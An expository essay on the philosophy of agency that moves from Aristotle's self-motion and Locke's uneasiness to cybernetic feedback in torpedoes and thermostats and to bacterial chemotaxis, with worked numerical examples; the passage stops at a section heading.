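# Agency as self-initiated movement toward a goal, and how unmet goals start and end action

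## The definition and its origins

In the philosophy of action, an agent is a system that does things, rather than one to which things merely happen. A dog trotting to its bowl is an agent in this sense, but a ball rolling away from somebody's foot is not. Philosophers have drawn this distinction in several ways. On one old definition, an agent is a system that sets itself moving toward a goal, moves because the goal is still unmet, and stops when it has met the goal. A goal is the state that the behaviour is for, whether or not the system represents that state.

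The definition joins three claims. Each answers a question that one can put to any candidate for agency, be it a torpedo, a mouse or a computer program:

- The movement starts in the system itself. (What starts the movement?)
- The movement has a goal. (What directs it?)
- The movement ends when the system meets the goal. (What ends it?)

A movement can fit some of these claims without fitting the others. A muscle twitch starts inside the body but has no goal. A man who searches a beach for a lost ring starts the search himself and has a goal, but nightfall may end the search before he finds the ring. A stone that rolls into a hollow stops in a definite place but has no goal of getting there.

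The claim about starting distinguishes an agent from a passive mechanism, a system that receives all its motion from outside. It is also the vaguest of the three, since "in the system itself" has no agreed meaning. If the smell of food got the dog to its feet, it is unclear whether the dog or the food started the walk. This puzzle is older than the definition, whose parts come mainly from Aristotle and John Locke. Aristotle asked how an animal can move itself at all, and held that the goal it has in view sets the limit of its movement. Locke, writing in the late seventeenth century, argued that uneasiness at the lack of something moves people to act. Neither combined the three claims in the form given above.

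### Aristotle on self-motion

To move something here means to set it in motion, as a hand moves a stick. A self-mover would have to do this to itself, and it is hard to see how anything could. Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), calls this the problem of self-motion. Aristotle's predecessors could easily answer that the soul is already in motion and moves the body by passing its motion on. Aristotle could not use that answer because he held that the soul is not the kind of thing that can be in motion.

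In *Physics*, Aristotle gives the example of a man whose hand moves a stick, which pushes a stone. He argues that such a chain cannot go back forever, because without a first mover nothing would begin it. In this example the first mover is the man, who does not need a further push to move.

However, the man does not move himself as a whole. Whatever causes a change already has the feature it imparts (a hot thing heats), while whatever undergoes the change does not have it yet. A thing that heated itself as a whole would therefore be hot and not hot at once, and a man who taught himself in this sense would be learning the same lesson he was teaching. Aristotle concludes that every self-mover has one part that causes the motion and another that undergoes it. The part that causes the motion must itself be unmoved, or we would have to look again for a first mover inside the animal.

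He also gives a way of finding where a self-mover begins and ends. Suppose that A causes motion while remaining unmoved, that A moves B, and that B moves C. The whole of A, B and C moves itself, and would still do so without C. It would not do so without A, because B only passes on the motion it receives. Strictly, then, the self-mover is A together with B. When a man pushes a stone with a stick, for example, the man is the self-mover and the stick is an addition he could drop. What starts a movement therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and the boundary has to include the part that starts the movement.

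Aristotle denies that fire moves itself, even though it rises with nobody lifting it. He argues that anything that can cause itself to walk can also cause itself not to walk, and fire has no such power over its rising. Self-movement therefore requires the ability to stop as well as to start, so a system with an inner source of motion that it could never shut off would not qualify.

Aristotle describes the two parts in an animal, and how one acts on the other, in a short treatise, *On the Motion of Animals*, and in some passages of his work on the soul. Corcilius sets out his account in three stages. First, the animal perceives an object of its desire. Strictly, the unmoved mover is the animal's awareness of the object, so food it has not noticed moves nothing. Desire follows, and it is partly a bodily event, in which a pleasant object heats the body and a painful one chills it. Desire is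 a "moved mover" because perception sets it off and it sets off other things in turn. The heating or chilling expands or contracts a gaseous substance near the heart, which Aristotle called connate pneuma, and this turns the change of temperature into mechanical force on tendons and joints. In the last stage, the limbs move and carry the animal toward the object or away from it. The physiology is obsolete, but the order of the stages would stay the same if one replaced heat and pneuma with nerve signals and muscle contraction.

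Chapter 7 of the treatise has the best-known example. Someone has an appetite for drink, sense, imagination or thought identifies something as drink, and "straightway I drink". Aristotle compares this with drawing a conclusion from two premises, except that the conclusion is an action. One premise concerns the good (drink is what I want) and the other concerns the possible (here is some). Action requires both, so a thirsty man in a desert does not drink, and neither does a man beside a well who has already drunk his fill. No deliberation is required, since Aristotle remarks that the mind passes over obvious premises, which is why we do quickly what we do without reflection. Corcilius reads the whole passage as an account of how desire triggers movement in any animal, including insects.

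In a contrasting example from the same chapter, a man thinks that no man should walk and that he is a man, and at once he remains at rest. Aristotle thus counts staying still among the things an animal can do by itself. The word "movement" in the definition must therefore cover standing still on purpose, as a sentry does.

Aristotle compares animals to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers and strings and sets the whole figure moving. He says animals differ in that their parts change in quality, growing warmer or colder, larger or smaller, and that sensations and ideas can cause those changes. On his account, a slight change near the heart can produce a great one in the limbs, just as moving a rudder by a hair's breadth swings the prow of a ship.

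The question Aristotle took most seriously was what causes an animal to start moving. If an animal at rest could begin to move with no prior cause, then perhaps the universe could too, but he held that there had always been motion. He replied that the animal was never wholly at rest. Its surroundings produce many motions in its body, some of these stir thought or appetite, and appetite then moves the whole animal. He gives the example of animals that sleep while they digest food, then wake and move about when the nourishment spreads through their bodies. In a later chapter of the *Physics*, he even says that an animal's movement from place to place is "not strictly originated" by the animal.

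Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, argues that an agent's movement can start in the agent even when it depends on outside causes. A torn rag drifts down a creek because the water carries it, while a duck on the same creek swims against the current. The duck depends on much that it does not control, including its breathing, its digestion and water firm enough to push against, but its swimming is its own because its perception, imagination and desire determine where it goes. On this reading, a "self-initiated" movement can have outside causes, provided they work through the animal's own desire rather than by carrying its body along, as a current does.

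The same reading excludes motions that begin inside the body but are not the animal's doing. Corcilius describes two groups of these. The first, which includes digestion, involves neither awareness nor desire. The second includes the pounding of the heart, which can follow from the animal's awareness of something it sees, but not from a desire that its heart should pound. For Aristotle, these are motions of a part, and the animal as a whole moves itself only when awareness leads to desire and desire leads to the movement. Modern causal theories of action keep much of this requirement.

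Aristotle says less about why movement stops than about why it starts. In chapter 6 of *On the Motion of Animals*, he writes that living things always move for the sake of something, and that this object is "the term of all their movement, the end, that is, in view", where "term" means limit. He contrasts animals with the heavens, which he believed to be in eternal motion and so without such a limit. The claim that an agent's movement ends when the goal is met descends from this passage, but the passage identifies only where the movement ends and doesn't describe a process that ends it. Chapter 7 explains in detail why the thirsty man raises the cup, but not what makes him put it down.

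### Locke on power and uneasiness

In "Of Power", a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke divides power into active power, the ability to make a change, and passive power, the ability to receive one. For example, fire has the power to melt gold, and gold has the power to be melted.

He then asks where we get our idea of active power. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, the ball's motion is "bare passion", in the old sense of something undergone. When that ball strikes another, it passes on the motion it received and loses as much as the other gains. An observer sees motion transferred but never sees it begin. In Aristotle's terms, the billiard ball is a B or a C with no A. We get our clear idea of beginning a motion from ourselves, when we find that by a mere thought we can move parts of our bodies that were at rest.

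The billiard ball has become the standard picture of a passive mechanism, but Locke's own claim is narrower than later writers' use of it. The definition of agency borrows his contrast for a purpose he did not give it. He says that he is asking how we come by an idea, and he leaves open whether matter has active power. He also does not reserve the word "action" for self-started motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* points out that he elsewhere counts the convulsive leg movements of St Vitus's dance as actions, although they happen to the sufferer much as a push would.

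Locke changed his mind between editions about what moves the will. In the first edition he held that the greater good determines the will or, in his more careful statements, that the appearance of the greater good does, so people do what they judge best. In 1692 his friend William Molyneux objected that this made all sins come from the understanding, so that a man would be damned for understanding no better than he does. Locke rewrote the chapter for the second edition of 1694, where he holds that "the motive to change is always some uneasiness" and that the only motive for continuing in the same state or action is present satisfaction in it. Uneasiness covers all bodily pain and all disquiet of mind. Desire is the uneasiness we feel from lacking some good.

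The argument rests mostly on two examples. In the first, a man is convinced that plenty is better than poverty, but he will not act to escape poverty as long as he is content with it and feels no uneasiness. In the second, a drunkard sees that his health is failing and his money is running out, and he agrees that these losses outweigh the pleasure of wine and idle company. Between bouts he resolves to stop. But at his usual drinking hour he misses his companions and his drink, and this uneasiness makes him return to the tavern, promising himself that this is the last time. Ignorance cannot explain his return, since he sees the better course and approves of it.

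The examples show that judging something better is not enough to produce action. They are weaker evidence that uneasiness is always needed, since one could say that the contented poor man does not want wealth without claiming that wanting has to be unpleasant. Locke links wanting to uneasiness largely by definition, by describing desire as a kind of uneasiness. But Glauser, in *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, agrees with the commentator Jonathan Bennett that Locke's text leaves it unclear whether uneasiness is the same as desire, a cause of it or an effect of it.

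Locke also offers three arguments that do not rest on examples. First, even a little pain spoils our happiness, so we try to remove pain before we pursue any further pleasure. Second, if the greater good in view moved us, everyone who believed in heaven would pursue it steadily, but they do not. Third, an absent good cannot act on the will because it does not exist yet, whereas uneasiness is already present in the mind. The third argument is the most interesting for the definition because it explains how a state that does not obtain could cause anything. The present lack of that state, rather than the state itself, moves the person. But this argument does not count against the most careful statement of the first edition's view. The appearance of a good is also present in the mind, and if a present uneasiness can move someone, Locke still has to explain why a present judgement cannot.

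For Locke, the most pressing uneasiness that a person judges removable at the time ordinarily moves the will, even if a stronger one is present. The requirement that it seem removable has the same role as Aristotle's premise of the possible. Locke adds that people can usually suspend a desire while they examine it. Glauser stresses that the suspended desire remains, though it causes no act of will for the time being. An unmet goal can therefore trouble someone without leading to movement.

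Under the definition, the unmet goal moves the agent from beginning to end. Locke instead explains changes of action by uneasiness and the continuation of an action by satisfaction. Glauser takes continuing an action to be the only case in which uneasiness does not determine the will. This fits someone who keeps playing the piano because they enjoy it, but it fits less well someone trudging home in the rain, who takes no satisfaction in the walk and carries on because home is still some way off.

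The economist Ludwig von Mises later developed another version of the doctrine. He built his general theory of action on what his followers call the action axiom, the proposition that human beings purposely use means to reach ends they desire. In *Human Action*, he writes that the incentive to act is always some uneasiness, and that a perfectly contented man would not act. The wording is close to Locke's, but Mises defines contentment as the state that does not and cannot result in action. His claim is therefore true by definition, and no observation of poor men or drunkards could test it. Locke's version is more useful for testing the definition of agency against cases because it could turn out to be false.

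### Three senses of "unmet"

These disagreements stem from an ambiguity in the phrase "unmet goal". It can mean that the goal state is absent, that the agent believes it is absent, or that the agent feels its absence. The three usually occur together in ordinary life, so the differences are easy to miss.

Creatures with beliefs seem to act because they believe a goal is unmet, and whether it is actually unmet matters only insofar as it affects that belief. For example, a woman wants her front door locked while she is out. Halfway to work she comes to believe that she left it unlocked, and she turns back. The door was locked all along, so she turned back because of her belief and not because her goal was unmet. If the door were unlocked but she was sure she had locked it, she would keep walking even though her goal was unmet.

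An agent can also believe that things could be better without feeling any lack. She might realise that the door is open but not much mind today. Locke's contented pauper knows he is poor and grants that wealth would be better, but he feels no lack. The example does not settle whether wealth is an unmet goal of his or not a goal of his at all. If having a goal requires feeling some pull toward it, wealth is not his goal, and the definition does not apply to his case. If acknowledging a good is enough, he is a counterexample to the claim that unmet goals move agents.

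Aristotle's account belongs mainly with the second sense, because the animal moves when it perceives or imagines the object of its desire. This awareness can be mistaken, since he allows that a seeming good may take the place of a real one. But he also makes pleasure and pain part of the process, so his account involves feeling as well. Locke and Mises clearly mean the third sense. A system with neither beliefs nor feelings could have unmet goals only in the first sense.

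The ambiguity also applies to what ends a movement. The woman who turned back stops worrying when she tries the handle, although the door had been locked the whole time. She would also have stopped if the door had been unlocked but a stuck handle had made her think it was locked. "It stops when the goal is met" can therefore mean that the state has come about, that the agent believes it has, or that the uneasiness has gone, as when a painkiller relieves a toothache without treating the tooth.

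### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Goals also differ in whether an agent can complete them. An achievement goal is one the agent can complete, such as reaching home, which leaves nothing to pursue once the walker is through the door. A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true, such as staying warm, and is never completed. Someone who has been warm all evening will still have that goal in the morning.

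The definition fits achievement goals well, but its claim about stopping is harder to apply to maintenance goals. Suppose a man sitting by a fire begins to feel cold, gets up, puts on a log and sits down again. The return of warmth ends his activity, but his goal of staying warm continues. The claim can still hold if it is applied to each bout of activity separately. Engineers describe a thermostat in much this way, as a device whose corrections reduce the gap that triggered them. On this reading, stopping shows only that the system has nothing to correct for the moment, not that it has finished with its goal.

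Locke's remark about satisfaction comes closest to allowing for maintenance goals, since he accepts that a person may stay in a state because it is satisfying. But his satisfied person has no motive to change anything, and keeping things as they are often takes work. Someone who is warm indoors puts on a coat before going out into the snow. She is already in the goal state, knows it, and feels no cold. Locke could answer that the thought of the cold makes her slightly uneasy now, and no doubt it sometimes does, but people often put on a coat without any discomfort they could report. They act because they expect that a goal they are now meeting will soon be unmet, and none of the three senses covers this when taken as a description of the present moment.

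## A homing torpedo and a thermostat

A homing torpedo steers toward a ship using signals from the ship, such as propeller noise. A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a set temperature. Neither device has beliefs or feelings, so an unmet goal can only mean that the goal state is absent. If the definition of agency fits these devices, something can be an agent without having a mind.

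In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines are purposeful in themselves. Their short essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

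### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, ignoring the object's internal workings. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then divide behaviour in four steps.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside. A thrown stone is passive and so, more contentiously, is a soaring bird. Locke's billiard ball would also be passive, while a torpedo running on its own batteries is active. This gives "starts in the system itself" one clear meaning, but it covers only the source of the energy, not what releases it. For example, a set mousetrap stores the energy for its own snap, but the mouse triggers it.

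In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They define a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with some other object or event, in time or in space. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order.

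Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that all machines are purposeful. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

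The essay then divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change the movement while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast to correct, whereas the torpedo corrects its course as it goes. The essay also states that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the example of the snake. In *Organisms as Agents*, a study of how biologists and philosophers have compared living things with machines, Nahas (2025) suggests that a signal from the frog starts the strike but does not guide it.

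Only some behaviour with feedback is predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's.

### Negative feedback in numbers

In negative feedback, the difference between the present state and the goal state causes changes that reduce it. Engineers call this difference the error. Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees to the right of its target. At each step it measures the error and turns back by *k* times that amount, which multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). After *n* corrections the error is 10(1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. Negative numbers in the table mean that the torpedo is pointing to the left of the target.

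| *k* | Error in degrees at the start and after each of three corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | One correction removes the error |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | The torpedo overshoots but settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | The swings never die down |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | The swings grow |
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | The torpedo turns further away |

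The error shrinks only when *k* lies between 0 and 2. In the last row the torpedo turns the wrong way, which is positive feedback. At *k* = 2.2 every turn is in the right direction but too large, so each one leaves the torpedo further off course on the other side.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same fault in a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots by more each time and misses. Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot like this when they tried to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Patients with this tremor show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The 1943 essay suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control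 the feedback in purposeful movement.

The arithmetic matters to the definition of agency in two ways. An unmet goal can keep a system moving without bringing it closer to the goal. At *k* = 2.2, for example, each turn produces a larger error. At *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a degree after ten corrections but never quite reaches zero. A system that stopped only at zero error would never stop, so "it stops when the goal is met" has to mean that it stops when the error is small enough.

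### Finishing and pausing

The torpedo has an achievement goal. Its heading error controls the rudder but not the motor, so the torpedo keeps going even when it points straight at the ship and the error is zero. The explosion ends the run. In one sense the torpedo stops because it has met its goal, but only because meeting the goal destroys it. If it misses, it keeps going until its power runs out. Aristotle argued that fire does not move itself, because it cannot also stop itself, and the same objection applies to this torpedo.

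The thermostat has a maintenance goal. Suppose it turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The room can go on warming and cooling between those temperatures all winter, so there is no "final condition" unless one counts the end of each bout of heating. In this the thermostat resembles the clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude. Yet it fits another description in their essay, of teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the error.

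Unlike the torpedo, the thermostat can also bring about its own stopping. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains this with a toilet tank. An open valve lets in water, which lifts a float that closes the valve, so the valve "does in a sense close itself". In the same way, the heater warms the air until the thermostat turns the heater off. Sunshine through the window would also turn the heater off, because the thermostat responds to the room's temperature regardless of what warmed the room.

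### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

The philosopher Richard Taylor argues in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the essay's definitions are too loose. He points out that a still object counts as "behaving" if things around it move, since its relation to them changes. He also objects that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", and takes them to mean only that two things have some mutual relationship.

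If that is all a goal requires, many things have goals. Nahas reports Taylor's example of a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. The clock has reached a final condition that has a definite relation in time to an event, the start of the year, so its behaviour was purposeful under the definition. A roulette wheel would also become purposeful if somebody added a weight to it.

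Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, appeared in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They remark that Taylor seems to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in the essay. According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful and added the compass needle, revising their classification to allow passive behaviour to have a purpose. This was consistent, but it gave up the requirement that a purposeful object supply its own energy, which had excluded many objects that merely settle into place.

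The philosopher Mark Bedau later showed how hard it is to exclude such objects by other means. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, he argues that a marble in a bowl passes the usual outward tests for having a goal, because it returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push, although hardly anyone would say that it has one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, match the corrections to the disturbances. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights reduce the flow of steam when the engine runs too fast. The correction disappears if the governor is disconnected, but Bedau answers that the marble's correction also disappears if the bowl is smashed. He concludes that no purely descriptive test will work, because having a goal involves value.

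A defender could point out that a thermostat measures an error and the marble doesn't, but checking this means looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and Wiener refused to do. They insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", whatever the structure of the thing that acts. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls were driving instead of a human. The challenge is fair, since the man has the same reason to get out of the way in either case, but it depends on there being a man to chase.

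Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that attaining a goal requires signals from the goal. A ship can send signals, but people also look for things that are not there and so cannot send any. Nahas traces this problem to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who in 1918 described someone hunting for a pin. The searcher is not responding to any particular pin and can keep hunting when there is no pin in the room. Taylor raised the problem against the 1943 essay, and Israel Scheffler returned to it in 1959 as the problem of the missing goal-object. If having a purpose is a relation to another object, it should be impossible when the object does not exist, but a cat can wait for a mouse at an empty mousehole.

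The thermostat suggests that feedback does not need the goal to exist, so long as the system has some standard for comparison. When the room is at 17 degrees and the dial is at 20, the device compares the current air temperature with its own setting. It needs no signal from a 20-degree room, which does not yet exist.

A setting like this may be a simple internal representation of the goal, something inside the system that stands for the goal state. A representation would solve the missing-goal problem, since the searcher can represent a pin whether or not there is one. It would also rule out most of the cases that made the definition too broad, because nothing in the broken clock stands for the new year, or in the marble for the bottom of the bowl. And it would explain how a system can have a goal that it fails to reach. Taylor went on to explain purpose by desires and beliefs, which are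 richer representations.

Even if the system represented a goal, the essay's definition of behaviour would still imply that a motionless rock behaves whenever a bird flies past. It would also remain unclear whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to its maker, and what starts the movement, since a system may store a goal for months before something triggers it to act.

### Does a thermostat start its own movement?

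The heater comes on because the room has cooled, but an outside prompt doesn't by itself rule out self-initiated movement. The dog in the earlier example got up because it smelled food, and very few animal movements would qualify if they couldn't have an outside prompt.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that this answer combines. A triggering cause makes a behaviour happen at a particular time, while a structuring cause is whatever set up the system so that the trigger produces that behaviour. When the heater comes on at ten past six, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature, and the structuring cause is people designing the thermostat and wiring it to the heater. If they had wired it to a doorbell, the same fall in temperature would have rung the bell.

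The thermostat and the dog both have outside triggers, so the difference between them must lie in the structuring causes. People set up the thermostat. The dog goes to its bowl partly because it has gone there before and found food. Dretske holds that an animal's behaviour can be its own because of this kind of learning. The owner who filled the bowl also shaped the dog, but he did so through the dog's own actions and their results. Nothing that happens when a thermostat switches on changes how it will respond next time.

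In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as one chosen for the job. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese, a mouse that is after cheese will switch to going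 left once it has learned of the swap over repeated trials. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. A mouse that goes right out of habit will not switch in either case.

A thermostat fails this test because it can correct the room's temperature but cannot adjust when the effects of its own actions change. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. In feedback terms, the alteration has made *k* negative, and the thermostat cannot change it back. A torpedo with crossed rudder cables would steer away from the ship for the same reason.

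Kenton and colleagues note, however, that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. The same goes for many AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished program generally does not if its makers have fixed its way of acting. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them, which is close to what Dretske would call their structuring cause.

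A pass-or-fail test of agency may be too strict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, treat agency as a matter of degree and rank a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human. They list several ways in which systems differ, including how many options they have (a thermostat can set only the heater's output) and how quickly and effectively they adapt. They also note that a system's agency depends on which variables the model includes. For example, a man with a broken sprinkler has no agency in a model that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

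Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency as a whole. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions can be judged only relative to a prior choice, and they call the four choices a reference frame. One can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick, much as in Aristotle's example. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables one includes. One could say that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A working thermostat adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that links temperature to heating.

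Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples support only the weaker claim that one has to make them. They leave open which frames are defensible, and mention that one could prefer those that best predict or explain what a system does. By that standard, the broken thermostat's supposed goal is a poor choice, because we can predict the thermostat's behavior just as well from the fact that its output is stuck.

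The choice of boundary changes whether the thermostat starts its own movement. If the system is the thermostat alone, the fall in temperature comes from outside. If the system is the whole house, including its air, walls and heater, the temperature falls inside it and the house starts its own heating. But the larger boundary doesn't help with the causal test, since a house whose heater cools the air will keep getting colder until somebody fixes it.

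## A bacterium swimming toward food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims toward many of the sugars and amino acids dissolved in the water around it. Biologists use the term chemotaxis for movement directed by chemicals. Nobody built the cell or chose a setting for it, so one objection to treating a thermostat as an agent doesn't apply here. Biologists also know the cell's machinery well enough to explain what makes it turn.

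### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, it has six to eight flagella, rigid filaments that it rotates like corkscrews. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot until it faces a new direction. A run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell typically swims at 20 micrometres, or ten body lengths, a second. Berg (1988) shows the track of one cell that made 26 runs and tumbles in about 30 seconds in a liquid with no gradient to follow.

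The cell cannot aim, because the direction it faces after a tumble is largely random, and even during a run, collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds. But it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising, which lengthens its runs, and more often when the concentration is falling, which shortens them.

That is enough to carry the cell up a gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can swim only straight up or straight down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and is equally likely to face either way after a tumble. Its upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.9 seconds, so one run each way leaves it 24 − 18 = 6 micrometres further up. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.3 seconds in total, so the cell climbs at about 2.6 micrometres a second, even though half of its runs go down the gradient.

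To do this, the cell must detect whether the concentration is rising. It could compare its front with its back, or the present with the recent past. Macnab and Koshland (1972) tested these possibilities in *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a new, uniform concentration of attractant and watched them under a microscope. A sudden rise in concentration suppressed tumbling for a while, and a sudden fall increased it. Comparing front with back would have revealed no difference, so the bacteria were comparing the present with the recent past.

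Segall, Block and Berg, in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), measured how far back the comparison goes in *E. coli*. The concentration over the past second counts positively, the concentration over the three seconds before that counts negatively, and the cell responds to the difference. If the concentration averaged 12 units over the past second and 10 over the previous three, the difference is +2 and the cell becomes less likely to tumble. If the concentration was 12 throughout, the difference is zero.

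The chemistry behind this has four steps, which *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* sets out:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface and change their shape.
2. The change of shape inhibits CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY carrying phosphate is the signal for tumbling. With less of it, the cell runs for longer.
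4. Over the next few seconds, an enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors. This restores the activity of CheA even though the attractant is still there. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags when the concentration falls.

The last step, called adaptation, also gives the cell its memory. The tags lag behind the concentration, so they reflect what it was a few seconds ago. Segall and colleagues found that mutants unable to add or remove the tags responded to the concentration over the past second much as normal cells do, but these mutants did not compare it with the concentration in the seconds before.

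### No target and no arrival

Unlike a thermostat, *E. coli* has no setting to compare its surroundings with. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains that adaptation makes the response depend only on differences in concentration. Only the cell's own rate of tumbling returns to a fixed level.

The cell also has no record of where the food is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the bacterium receives only a series of stronger and weaker intensities. An observer sees a cell moving through space toward a source, but the cell has no access to its own changes of position. It moves toward food without any stored representation of a goal.

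A bacterium runs and tumbles even when no attractant is present, and its chance of tumbling is essentially the same however long ago it last tumbled. A food gradient changes when the cell turns, but it does not start the swimming. Aristotle similarly said that animals are never wholly at rest before they set off.

The cell keeps swimming after it reaches the food. At the peak the concentration levels off, tumbling returns to its usual rate, and the cell swims past. The concentration then falls and the cell tumbles sooner, which gives it a chance of turning back. Over time the cells gather around the peak while still swimming.

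*The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* shows that climbing toward a peak and staying near it require different responses. A response designed only to keep cells near the peak would make them drift down the gradient at first. The response that Segall and colleagues measured closely matches a compromise between the two. The claim that an agent stops once it meets its goal therefore fits the bacterium even worse than it fits the thermostat.

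### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues propose a definition of agency that does not depend on stopping. They begin with a description that they expect to be uncontroversial, of a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms. A norm here is a standard that the system can meet or fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, so that law is not a norm for them. From this description they draw three conditions:

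- Individuality: the system defines its own boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interaction with the environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates that interaction by its own norms.

The first condition addresses the worry that an agent's boundary is arbitrary. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for systems that form their own boundaries. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) gives a simple chemical example. Substance A turns into B and waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food to make two molecules of A, and the cycle repeats. The membrane molecules assemble into a skin around the reactions and keep them together.

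Each process in such a network depends on another and supports another, and would run down by itself. This dependence gives an observer a reason to count some things as part of the system and not others. The food is outside the system because it does not depend on the network, though the network depends on it. A thermostat has no boundary of this kind, since its switch and casing would last just as well apart.

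The same network supplies norms. The membrane has to let in food quickly enough to keep the cycle going and slowly enough that the cell does not burst. These requirements hold whether or not anyone cares about the cell. A thermostat's standard of 20 degrees comes from the people who want a warm room, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only satisfies norms from outside, for instance by optimising a function that someone else has fixed, is not a model of agency. The science writer Philip Ball similarly writes in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023) that programming a robot gives it only "pseudo-agency", because the designer imposes the goal.

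Failure affects a bacterium differently from a thermostat, even if natural selection gave the bacterium its receptors much as an engineer gave the thermostat its dial. A cell that keeps swimming away from food eventually breaks down, along with the machinery that made it swim. This difference does not restrict agency to living things. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, could have norms of their own, and they suggest studying this possibility with robots.

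### The gliding bird

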